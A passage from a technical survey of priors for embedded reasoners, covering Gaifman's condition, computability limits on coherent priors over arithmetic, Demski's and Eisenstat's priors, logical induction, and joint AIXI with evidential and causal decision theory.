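Suppose the agent puts half its prior on the copying law and half on a fair coin that decides each round separately. The probability that the first ten rounds all match is 1/2 + 1/2,048. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that they all match approaches 1/2, which is the law's prior, so the condition holds. After ten matches, the law's posterior is 1,024/1,025.

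The condition can fail because a theory about rounds may have models with extra objects besides rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, which no amount of counting reaches. The following sentence has models of this kind only:

C(1), and C(t + 1) whenever C(t), but not C(t) for some t.

An agent that is certain of this hidden-exception sentence assigns probability 1 to each C(n) and probability 0 to the copying law, no matter how many matches it sees. Hutter and colleagues construct a similar case, in which the single exception is a number that no term of the language names.

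Another way to connect laws with their instances is to change the language. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, allows countably infinite conjunctions, so that "C(1) and C(2) and so on" is one sentence. The drawback is that sentences can be infinitely long.

### Priors over arithmetic

Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982) combined the language of arithmetic with empirical predicates such as C. In their framework, every model contains exactly the ordinary whole numbers, and models differ only in the empirical facts. Mercier and colleagues prove that this fixed domain implies Gaifman's condition. If every object has a name, then "some round fails to match" is true in exactly the models where round 1 fails, or round 2 fails, and so on. Its probability is therefore the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n rounds fails.

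The fixed domain also gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, and the previous section showed that no formula of arithmetic can define such a prior. Gaifman and Snir responded by considering only simple empirical sentences, such as "round 7 matches and round 9 does not". A formula can define the prior's values on these sentences, and those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason for choosing such a rich language. For example, a law about all prime-numbered rounds is not among the simple sentences.

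Removing the fixed domain is not enough. Suppose P gives probability 1 to everything the usual axioms of arithmetic prove and satisfies Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues show that P must then give probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence that is true in the ordinary whole numbers and 0 to every one that is false. The proof starts with sentences stating that some number has a property a calculation can check. If such a sentence is true, the axioms prove that a specific number has the property, so the sentence has probability 1. If it is false, the axioms refute each instance, and Gaifman's condition gives the sentence probability 0.

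The argument extends step by step to more complex sentences. Negation swaps 0 and 1. If a sentence begins with a further "for some number", it has probability 1 when one of its instances does. Otherwise all its instances have probability 0, and the limit is 0 as well. An agent with this prior can't be 90 per cent confident that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because the prior assigns that sentence probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, before the agent has thought about it.

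Mercier and colleagues therefore drop Gaifman's condition. They require only that whatever the axioms prove has probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B when the axioms prove the two incompatible. A standard construction gives a limit-computable prior that meets these requirements. It goes through a list of all sentences, adding each one to the theory if it is consistent with what is already there, and adding its negation otherwise. The prior is limit-computable because a program can output "consistent" at first and change its answer if it finds a contradiction. The final theory contains either each sentence or its negation, so the prior gives probability 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to all others.

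An agent with only one such theory can't learn, so Mercier and colleagues mix several that start from different empirical facts. In the copy world, one theory could start from a match in round 1 and another from a mismatch, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first percept rules out one of them. Each theory also fixes every later percept, so in this example the agent has nothing left to learn after round 1. If the remaining theory is wrong about a later round, the observation has probability zero and Bayes' rule no longer applies. The mixtures Mercier and colleagues describe are finite, and anything like the learning in the table would need an infinite one.

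A fully computable prior is impossible even under these weaker axioms. If a program could compute P, it could go through all sentences and keep either each sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds to have positive probability jointly with the sentences already kept. At least one always does, because the two joint probabilities add up to the probability of the sentences already kept, which is positive. The kept sentences would form a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic that a program can generate, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

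The proof also rules out priors that a program can only approach from below. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), a lower bound on P(not φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ), so the program could compute P. The argument does not apply to M because M is a semimeasure. The probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string, so approximating one from below does not approximate the other from above.

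### A prior over chosen models

Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition and give up computability. They use what they call separating models, in which any two named functions that differ do so at some named object, so hidden exceptions can't occur. They list all sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for the ith sentence, and give it a mass of 1/(i(i + 1)). The masses are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total mass of the chosen models in which it is true.

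Every sentence with a separating model therefore has positive probability. Hutter and colleagues prove that this property and Gaifman's condition are together necessary and sufficient for an agent to become certain, in the limit, of every general law that has a separating model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the copying law after n matches is P(law) / P(first n rounds match). Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls to P(law) as n grows, so the posterior rises to 1. If the law is third on the list, its probability is at least 1/12. The agent's total surprise at an endless run of matches is then at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, by the same reasoning as for programs.

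An even prior over histories lacks the first property because it gives the copying law probability zero. The agent therefore remains certain that a mismatch will come, no matter how many matches it has seen. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior must take general sentences into account even if the agent only wants to predict single cases.

A designer can also build in background knowledge. If the copying law should have a prior probability of 0.9, the method uses the distribution that meets this requirement and is closest to the original prior in relative entropy. In this simple case, it scales the probabilities of the models in which the law holds to total 0.9 and those of the rest to total 0.1, keeping the proportions within each group.

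The hidden-exception sentence is consistent, but it gets probability 0 if the only names for rounds are the ordinary numerals. The prior also depends on the order of the list and on which model is chosen for each sentence, much as M depends on its machine. A law in millionth place is guaranteed a probability of only about 10^(−12), or 40 bits. Even a small addition to the language, such as an operator for "the one object that has this property", could give the hidden exception a name, and runs of matches might then no longer confirm the law.

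No program can carry out the construction in general, because it would have to decide which sentences have separating models. Hutter and colleagues call their example of an agent that reasons this way "fictitious" and leave practical approximations as an open problem.

### A prior from random axioms

Demski's prior, by contrast, is limit computable but does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. A random process runs forever, generating sentences one at a time from a simple grammar in which shorter sentences are more likely. It discards any sentence that contradicts those it has kept. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting theory. Provable sentences always appear eventually, because they cannot contradict the sentences already kept, and contradictions never appear.

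Suppose the copy world has only two rounds, and the process draws with equal probability from five sentences: "both rounds match", "round 1 matches", "round 1 does not match", and the same pair for round 2. If it draws "both rounds match" first, both rounds are settled. If it draws "round 1 matches" first, three sentences can still settle round 2, and two of them imply a match. Across all the cases, the probability is 19/30 that a given round matches and 14/30 that both do. Seeing a match in round 1 therefore raises the probability of a match in round 2 from 19/30, or 0.63, to 14/19, or 0.74. Without the sentence "both rounds match", the two rounds would be independent.

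In the full prior, the hidden-exception sentence has positive probability, since the process may draw it first. It predicts a match in every round the agent will ever see, so no observation counts against it relative to the copying law. The posterior of the law therefore does not approach 1. Demski acknowledges that belief in a generalisation need not approach certainty, and says that this fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. It does little harm to prediction, because the law itself has positive probability. The agent's surprise at an endless run of matches is therefore still finite, and its forecasts of the next match approach 1.

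Demski also compares the prior with one over programs that can print the bits of a sequence in any order and are discarded if they contradict themselves. He conjectures that reaching a conclusion under either prior takes at most a constant multiple of the evidence required under the other. This is weaker than the guarantee for M, where the extra evidence is a constant amount, because translating a program into logic may multiply its length. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a later version that draws Turing machines that list sentences, so a single draw can add an infinite set of axioms.

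Demski's algorithm estimates the probability of a sentence A by building random theories, each extended until it contains A or its negation, and recording the fraction that contain A. It can't verify that a theory is consistent, so it searches for contradictions for a limited time and removes the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction. The time limit grows with every new theory, and the fraction converges to the prior probability of A. Until the search is long enough to find a proof of A, the algorithm treats A like any unprovable sentence, and its estimate depends on how well A fits the other sentences in the theories it has drawn.

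## Updating when the consequences of a hypothesis are not yet known

Suppose a public program takes a starting number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a certain 2,048-bit number, and repeats this 10^14 times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't make it faster. At a million squarings per second, the program runs for about three years. An agent considers two hypotheses about its next percept. One is that the percept will be 1 if the program's final result is odd and 0 if it is even. The other is that a fair coin determines the percept. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2, then observes a 1.

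If the result is odd, the parity hypothesis gave this percept a likelihood of 1, and its posterior should be 2/3. If the result is even, the likelihood was 0 and the hypothesis is false. The agent needs to know which likelihood is correct to apply Bayes' rule now, but it won't know for three years.

A natural response is to treat the parity of the result as one more unknown, with a probability of 1/2.

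| Case | Prior | After a percept of 1 | After the result turns out odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rule, odd result | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Parity rule, even result | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin, odd result | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Coin, even result | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

After the percept, the agent still gives the parity rule a probability of 1/2, which it revises when the calculation ends. The percept also raises the agent's probability that the result is odd from 1/2 to 3/4, so the percept is evidence about a fact of arithmetic. Ordinary probability theory forbids this reasoning, even though it looks sensible.

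### Why coherence requires omniscience

A coherent probability function never gives a sentence a higher probability than any of its consequences. *Logical Induction* uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit. The result of the squaring program also follows from arithmetic, so the only coherent probabilities for "the result is odd" are 0 and 1, and two rows of the table should have been empty from the start.

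The usual defence of coherence is that an incoherent agent can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the result is odd. Anyone who knows the factors of the 2,048-bit number can work out the result in well under a second and buy or sell the ticket accordingly, so the agent is sure to lose 50 cents. An agent that is safe from every such bet is logically omniscient. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, since the bettor only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

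### Two early repairs

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. A person can know A, and know that A implies B, without having concluded B. Hacking therefore required the agent to give probability 1 only to what it knows, and to add probabilities only for alternatives that it knows exclude one another. A losing set of bets counts against the agent only if it could have recognised the loss from what it knew. Under these rules, the agent may give "the result is odd" a probability of 1/2 until the calculation ends.

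A probability of 0.99 is also allowed, which is a weakness. *Logical Induction* objects that relaxing the rule about consequences until someone finds a proof leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. An agent could even give 0.9 to a sentence and 0.2 to a longer sentence with the same meaning, as long as it hadn't noticed they were equivalent.

Daniel Garber's proposal of 1983 came out of a different puzzle, the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it. If the anomaly already has probability 1, conditioning on it changes nothing, so it can't support the new theory. Garber's answer was that physicists had learned something else, namely that the theory implies the anomaly. He added a basic sentence "H implies E" to the language for each hypothesis H and piece of evidence E, with the rule

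P(E | H and "H implies E") = 1

The added sentence can have any probability, so an agent can learn it like an ordinary fact. In the last column of the table, for example, the agent finishes the calculation three years after the percept. The probability of the parity rule still rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the agent learns that the rule implied the percept.

Garber's agent must still know every logical consequence of "and", "or" and "not". With 30 basic sentences there are over a billion combinations of true and false to check, and no known method is fast in every case. The rule also doesn't determine how probable "H implies E" should be before there is a proof, or how much discovering the implication should raise the probability of H. It does little to make the new sentence mean implication, since any other relation that guarantees E whenever H is true would satisfy it. Even so, after proving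 that no program can compute a coherent prior over arithmetic, Mercier and colleagues suggest starting again from nearly the same rule, perhaps with "impossible worlds" whose sentences contradict one another.

### An adversary who chooses the order of proofs

Suppose a computable agent obeys the logic of "and", "or" and "not" from the start and conditions on each theorem of arithmetic when a proof arrives. According to MIRI's chapter, its probabilities oscillate wildly instead of improving steadily, and an adversary can cause this without ever stating a falsehood.

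Let A be the law that the percept copies the action in every round, and suppose the agent gives A a probability of 1/2. The adversary has run many long calculations and knows their results B₁, B₂ and so on. The agent gives each of these true sentences a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent of A and of one another. The adversary proves "A is false or B₁ is true", which is a theorem because it follows from B₁. Conditioning on it removes the cases in which A is true and B₁ is false, which hold half of A's probability, so the odds of A drop from 1:1 to 1:2. Proving B₁ itself would have left them unchanged. After ten such theorems, each using a different Bᵢ, the odds are 1:1,024.

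The adversary then switches to theorems such as "A is true or C₁ is true", where the agent is equally unsure of C₁. Each one halves the odds of not-A, so 20 of them take the odds to 1,024:1 in favour of A. None of the calculations concerns the device that produces the percepts. If the adversary later proves B₁ by itself, the first theorem no longer affects the odds, but by then the adversary can have used a hundred new ones. The swings can therefore go on forever even if every theorem eventually appears.

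Changing the prior doesn't help if the new prior is computable and gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with the axioms. For any sentence A that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the adversary needs a sentence B that is provable from A and that the agent gives probability at most 2/3 given A. If there were no such B, the agent's probabilities given A would be above 2/3 for every sentence provable from A and below 1/3 for every sentence refutable from A. A program could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by computing these probabilities, but a strengthened form of Gödel's theorem shows that no such program exists. So B exists, and proving "A implies B" multiplies the odds of A by 2/3 or less. The updated probabilities are still computable, so the adversary can find another B and lower the odds of A again, or lower the odds of not-A in the same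 way.

### Eisenstat's prior

The agent in this story makes the same mistake people make in the Monty Hall puzzle, which is to use the content of an announcement but ignore how someone chose it. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Abram Demski presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that takes that choice into account.

Eisenstat's prior models nature as drawing true sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence some probability. Nature skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier draws by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Demski's own prior from random axioms is built in a similar way, but the update differs. When a proof of B arrives, Eisenstat's agent conditions on "B was the next sentence drawn", whereas the agent above conditioned only on "B is true".

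As long as the sentences announced so far leave A undecided, the next one is A with probability at least μ(A). The agent's probability for A therefore can't fall below μ(A), and by the same argument it can't rise above 1 − μ(not A). If μ gives A and not A 1/100 each, the adversary can only move the agent's probability for A between 0.01 and 0.99.

The probability of A also converges, to a value that depends on the whole collection of theorems but not on their order. At each stage, the probability depends only on which sentences nature could still draw, and each announcement can only remove sentences from that set. The set's total weight under μ therefore falls towards a limit, so the weight left for later announcements to remove shrinks to zero and the probability settles. If μ is computable, a program can calculate the agent's probabilities at each stage to any precision.

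A long sentence has a tiny weight under μ, so the adversary can still shift the agent's beliefs a great deal before they converge. The argument also guarantees only stability, so the agent may fail to notice, for instance, that about one in ten of the digits of π it has seen are 7s. Demski accordingly describes logical induction as "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty", though its probabilities are not exactly a Bayesian distribution. The attack defeats computable agents that condition on bare theorems, but Eisenstat's agent is Bayesian, so one reader of the post seems to have gone too far in concluding that a Bayesian approach to knowledge can't work for an embedded agent.

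### Logical induction

Logical induction starts from the Dutch book and weakens it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare the reasoner's probabilities to prices in a stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A probability of 0.5 on day n means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. The full definition in *Logical Induction* has four ingredients:

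- A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems, day by day.
- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, with every price between 0 and 1.
- A world is plausible on day n if it makes each sentence true or false in a way that fits the theorems published so far, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- A trader is a program that produces orders for day n in a time that grows at most polynomially with n. The size of an order may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously.

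A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all plausible worlds and all days, is bounded below but not above. A market that no trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has never risked more than $15 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so the market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, these shares, which cost $5, are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

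The person who knew the factors of the 2,048-bit number can still win 50 cents from a logical inductor. The criterion rules out only gains that grow without limit and come from strategies a fast program can carry out.

### Setting the prices

The algorithm has to choose prices that leave the traders nothing to gain, but the traders' orders depend on those prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one share at any other price would profit at every price. This trader is excluded because orders must vary continuously with prices. If a permitted trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

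To find such prices for many sentences at once, the proof considers a rule that adjusts each price by the size of the order:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old price

with the result cut off at 0 and 1, and sales counted as negative orders. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some list of prices stays the same under it. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it makes no profit in any world. A program can't always find the exact fixed point, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Over all days, these gains come to less than $1.

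This defeats one trader, but the algorithm has to defeat all of them, so it combines them into a single firm. It lists every trader by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit and stopping the program when the time runs out. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If an order could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down. For example, if a trader with $3 left places an order that could lose $6, the algorithm halves the order. A trader whose losses reach b dollars in some plausible world stops trading permanently.

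The firm's order is a weighted sum of the orders of every trader at every whole-number budget. The kth trader joins on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the traders' combined losses can't exceed $2. If any trader could exploit the market, some budgeted version of it could too, and that version's unlimited gains would outweigh the others' losses, so the firm would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the firm's total gains always stay below $1. Therefore no trader exploits the market.

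### An example with digits of π

Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the digit is far too hard to compute on day n, though the sentence is short.

Two traders can buy or sell shares at a price of p dollars. The first orders 4 · (0.10 − p) shares, because a tenth of the digits settled so far were 7s. The second assigns even odds to every open question and orders 0.50 − p shares. Their orders cancel when 0.90 − 5p = 0, which gives a price of 18 cents. At that price, the second trader buys 0.32 shares from the first.

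If one sentence in ten is true, the second trader pays 18 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average, and loses about 2.6 cents per sentence. Eventually it has to trade less to stay within its budget. When its orders have shrunk to a quarter of their former size, they balance the first trader's at a price of 12.4 cents, and the price moves towards 10 cents as the second trader runs out of money. The real algorithm has an ever-growing number of traders, but money moves between them in the same way.

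Other traders look for different errors. Suppose a share in each of the ten possible values of a digit sells for 12 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1, because only the share in the correct value pays out. The ten prices must therefore approach a total of $1, even while nobody can tell which value is right.

*Logical Induction* proves that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents, assuming that no rule of the kind available to traders picks out an infinite selection of these digits of π in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If such a rule exists, a trader can use it, and the prices will reflect it. When the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to $0 or $1.

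### What the criterion guarantees

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property in question. For example, if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying below 40 and selling above 60. A logical inductor's prices therefore converge for any order of theorems that a program can generate, and the adversary who selects the proofs can't keep them swinging. In the limit the prices are coherent, with theorems priced at $1 and contradictions at $0.

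Demski's earlier prior also has coherent limits, so the main advance is in the prices assigned before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program proves the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2", but the run may not finish until long after day n. The sentences are easy to write down, though, and *Logical Induction* proves that the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1. The reasoner learns the pattern from the cases already settled.

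The calibration result says that about 80 per cent of sentences priced at about 80 cents are true in the long run, but only if that proportion converges. It may not. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with one unpredictable digit determining whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, yet after a long block the proportion of true sentences so far will be far from 50 per cent.

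A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. For example, if the nth sentence in a series is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, the prices converge to 80 cents so closely that no trader can tell which side they will fall on. The copy world that reads the agent's memory and contradicts its forecast is the same case with a threshold of 50 cents. A related result, called self-trust, is that a logical inductor's present probability for a sentence, conditional on its future probability for that sentence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. The theorem blurs the threshold slightly because the self-referring sentences would be counterexamples if it were sharp.

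A designer can represent percepts with symbols that the axioms don't mention. The limiting prices then dominate the universal prior M and, unlike M, give positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic together. Conditioning the prices on a new sentence yields another logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, so the agent can learn from observations and proofs at the same time. On any given day, however, the prices may still be absurd. If the price of "φ and ψ" on day 17 is 12 cents and the price of ψ is 1 cent, the usual ratio would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 per cent, so the definition caps it at 1.

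This supplies the missing likelihood for the parity hypothesis only if the device runs a new squaring program in every round and the results look random to all traders. The price of "the nth result is odd" then approaches 1/2, the number in the table. With only one program and one percept, no theorem constrains the price before the three years are over.

### Speed and decisions

That limitation is general. Setting every price on day 23 to zero would still leave the market a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. A better theorem couldn't supply a general deadline either. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents if it is a theorem, and could do the same for every higher threshold below $1. We could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching simultaneously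 for a proof and for a price that breaks one of these deadlines. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. This procedure would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

Mercier and colleagues object that limit-computable priors are useless to a finite reasoner. This objection applies fully to a logical inductor's limiting prices. It has less force against the daily prices, which a program can compute exactly and which already follow patterns before proofs are found. The paper leaves open how to define a computable probability that "learns *logically*". Daily prices are an obvious candidate if one accepts that they obey the laws of probability only approximately, and after an unknown delay.

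A logical inductor can't become certain of every true general law from its instances either. No computable process can approach coherent beliefs that do this. A logical inductor for arithmetic comes to expect that no proof up to any given computable length will derive a contradiction from the axioms, but its probability that no proof of any length will do so stays below 1. Similarly, it may never become certain of the copying law, however many matches it sees.

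Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recommends logical induction for an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and must judge, before any proof is available, whether it will cooperate. Logical induction would give the agent a probability that the program will cooperate, but the agent would still have to decide what to do. The algorithm works through sentences without regard to which ones matter, so an agent with an hour to act can't direct it to the calculation its choice depends on.

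Comparing actions is also difficult. Suppose the agent in the copy world has proved that it will output 1, and the price of "I output 0" has fallen to exactly zero. By the paper's definition, every sentence then has probability 1 given that the agent outputs 0, including both "the percept is 0" and "the percept is 1". The agent therefore can't use the prices to work out which percept it would get by outputting 0.

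## Including the agent's own actions in its hypotheses

A logical inductor that is certain it will output 1 has no usable forecast for what would follow a 0. The universal prior avoids this problem because it gives every finite string a positive probability, since some program prints each one. If the strings list actions as well as percepts, the agent has a forecast for each action it could take, and its hypotheses describe its own behaviour along with the rest of the world. Including actions in this way is the simplest way to embed AIXI. Hutter listed alternatives to AIXI's mixture in 2003, and the only one that still seemed possible was to treat actions as random variables. Researchers mostly assumed that this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before Wyeth and Hutter, who call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

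### Joint AIXI

Write the history as a single string, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, and let ξ be the universal mixture over such strings. Each hypothesis νᵢ in the mixture has a prior weight wᵢ and gives probabilities to actions and percepts alike. After history h, the forecast for percept e if the agent takes action a is

ξ(e | ha) = Σ wᵢ(ha) · νᵢ(e | ha)

where the posterior weight of each hypothesis is

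wᵢ(ha) = wᵢ · νᵢ(ha) / ξ(ha)

Joint AIXI plans with these forecasts and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI does the same, but its posterior weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts, given the actions. In joint AIXI, νᵢ(ha) is the probability of the whole history, so a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the actions well, including action a, which the agent is considering but has not yet taken.

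Suppose joint AIXI enters the copy world with two hypotheses of equal weight. In the first, the percept copies the action and the agent outputs 1 with probability 0.8. In the second, the percept is a fair coin toss and the agent outputs 1 with probability 0.2. If the agent considers outputting 1, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and it expects a percept of 1 with probability 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 1/2 = 0.9. If it considers outputting 0, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and it expects a percept of 1 with probability 0.4. AIXI would keep both weights at 1/2 and get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the same two actions.

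Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention from outside, which reveals nothing about what led to it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write down both for a world with a hidden state s that influences the action as well as the percept:

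evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The only difference is whether the agent uses P(s | a) or P(s). This provably remains the only difference when the agent acts many times and conditions on its next action in each round.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, a transparent box holds $1,000, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor filled the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the opaque box being full before considering its own choice. A causal agent expects $500,000 from the opaque box alone and $501,000 from both, so it takes both. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from the opaque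 box alone and $11,000 from both, so it takes only the opaque box. It would still do so if the predictor were right only 50.1 per cent of the time.

Evidential reasoning can also go wrong. In Everitt and colleagues' other example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. An evidential agent refuses to stroke a kitten because doing so would be a sign of infection, even though it wouldn't cause one, so the agent misses a harmless pleasure. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much its followers win, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

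Conditioning on the action is the natural choice for Joint AIXI, because its mixture over strings contains only the probabilities of histories. A causal agent also needs to know which uncertainties belong to the hidden state and which are chance events that occur after the action. Two models can agree on the probability of every history and still lead a causal agent to different decisions because they divide these uncertainties differently.

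An agent could go further and condition on its whole future policy. Suppose the agent in the kitten example can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it conditions on its policy, it reasons that it would refuse any kitten it met, so it is probably healthy and doesn't need the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action pays for the test. Joint AIXI also conditions only on its next action. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach arguably short-sighted, but in this example conditioning on the whole policy seems less sensible.

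How much an agent's actions reveal about its environment depends on the prior. If the weight of each joint hypothesis were the weight of a policy times the weight of an environment, the actions would give no information about the environment, and the forecasts would match AIXI's up to a constant factor. The universal prior doesn't factor this way. Suppose the agent and the device that produces its percepts both run the same 1,000-bit routine. Describing them separately takes 2,000 bits for the two copies, but a joint program can store the routine once and call it twice. Worlds that contain something similar to the agent therefore get extra weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

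### A copy world that the joint mixture fails to learn

AIXI's total surprise in the copy world can't exceed the length of the copying program, whatever actions it takes. The joint mixture has no such guarantee, because a joint hypothesis must specify how the actions arise as well as that the percept copies the action.

If a program generates the actions, the guarantee holds again, because that program combined with the copying rule is itself a hypothesis. It also holds if the actions are coin tosses. Suppose a 20-bit program describes random actions and percepts that copy them. The agent's total surprise over n rounds is then at most n + 20 bits. Truly random actions account for about n bits, which leaves about 20 for the percepts. But if the actions are partly predictable and add only half a bit each, the bound leaves n/2 + 20 bits for the percepts, which grows without limit as n increases.

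Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the problem occurs by constructing an infinite sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the mixture's probability for the even bits doesn't converge to 1. In the copy world, the odd bits are the actions and the even bits are the percepts.

The proof exploits the probability that the mixture reserves for programs that go silent. An adversary builds a string after which the mixture expects nothing more:

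1. Choose a number n and start with the empty string.
2. Approximate the weights of the string's two continuations from below. If one of them exceeds 2^(−n), append the other bit.
3. Repeat step 2 for as long as possible.

Each added bit takes at least 2^(−n) off the weight of the string, so the process adds at most 2^n bits. After the last bit is added, the two continuations together have a weight of at most 2^(1−n). The string itself has a much larger weight, because a short program that contains n can follow the same steps, print the string and then wait forever for a continuation to pass the threshold. For n = 30, it takes about 10 bits to write down n, so the string's weight is about 2^(−10) or more, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the machine. Its continuations have a weight of at most 2^(−29), so the chance of any further bit is at most about one in 500,000.

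The adversary joins infinitely many such strings, with n large enough each time, and uses the result as the action sequence. For every program that prints some of these actions and then stops printing, a slightly longer program prints the copied history and stops just after an action, when a percept is due. The mixture therefore assigns a fixed share of its probability, infinitely often, to no percept appearing. No program can generate the adversary's actions, because the adversary must know when each string is complete, and no program can determine that in general.

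Wyeth and Hutter apply this to joint AIXI. Along the adversary's sequence, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero, while the probability under AIXI's mixture stays above a fixed positive number. The run's probability is the product of the probabilities in each round, so if the correct percept has probability 0.9 in a hundred of the rounds, those rounds alone reduce the product to about 0.00003.

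The failure is only partial. Lattimore and colleagues note that the correct percept always keeps at least a fixed share of the probability, and their argument also implies that the wrong percept's share shrinks to zero. An agent that only had to guess the likelier percept would eventually always be right. But it would never learn that some percept will arrive, so if it assigns zero reward to the possibility that no percept arrives, it would keep underestimating its future reward.

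### Normalising the mixture

The obvious fix is to divide each forecast by the total for both percepts, which removes the silence. If the mixture gives 0.30 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.69 to silence, the normalised forecast for the correct percept is 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised forecasts converge to 1 on every computable pattern of this kind, whatever the other bits are.

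Their proof is about programs that match the history so far and then print a wrong percept. Because the pattern is computable, a computer can detect the first wrong percept and cut the program off there, so that it prints one finite string and stops. As a history grows, the programs that print exactly that history and stop become negligible in weight compared with all the programs whose output begins with it, so the wrong percept's share of the weight also goes to zero.

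Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture therefore learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even against an adversary. Nobody has proved a bound on how long this takes. It is also not known whether the mixture learns noisy environments. For example, if the percept matches the action nine times in ten, the forecast should converge to 0.9, but the proof doesn't cover this case, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to it.

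Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that avoids the failure. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its percept forecasts, then mixes the environments. Past actions no longer affect the weights, so the mixture dominates AIXI's and its surprise in the copy world is bounded. An action can still count as evidence within a single hypothesis, because that hypothesis may itself be a mixture of several joint worlds. They describe the result as giving some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning while judging them by the causal standard.

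All these theorems let an adversary choose the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own, so the negative result is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. The best policy in the copy world is to output 1 forever. If joint AIXI settled on this policy, a program could generate the whole history, and the forecasts would converge even without normalisation. But nobody has shown that joint AIXI does settle on it, or that it behaves well in other reasonable environments.

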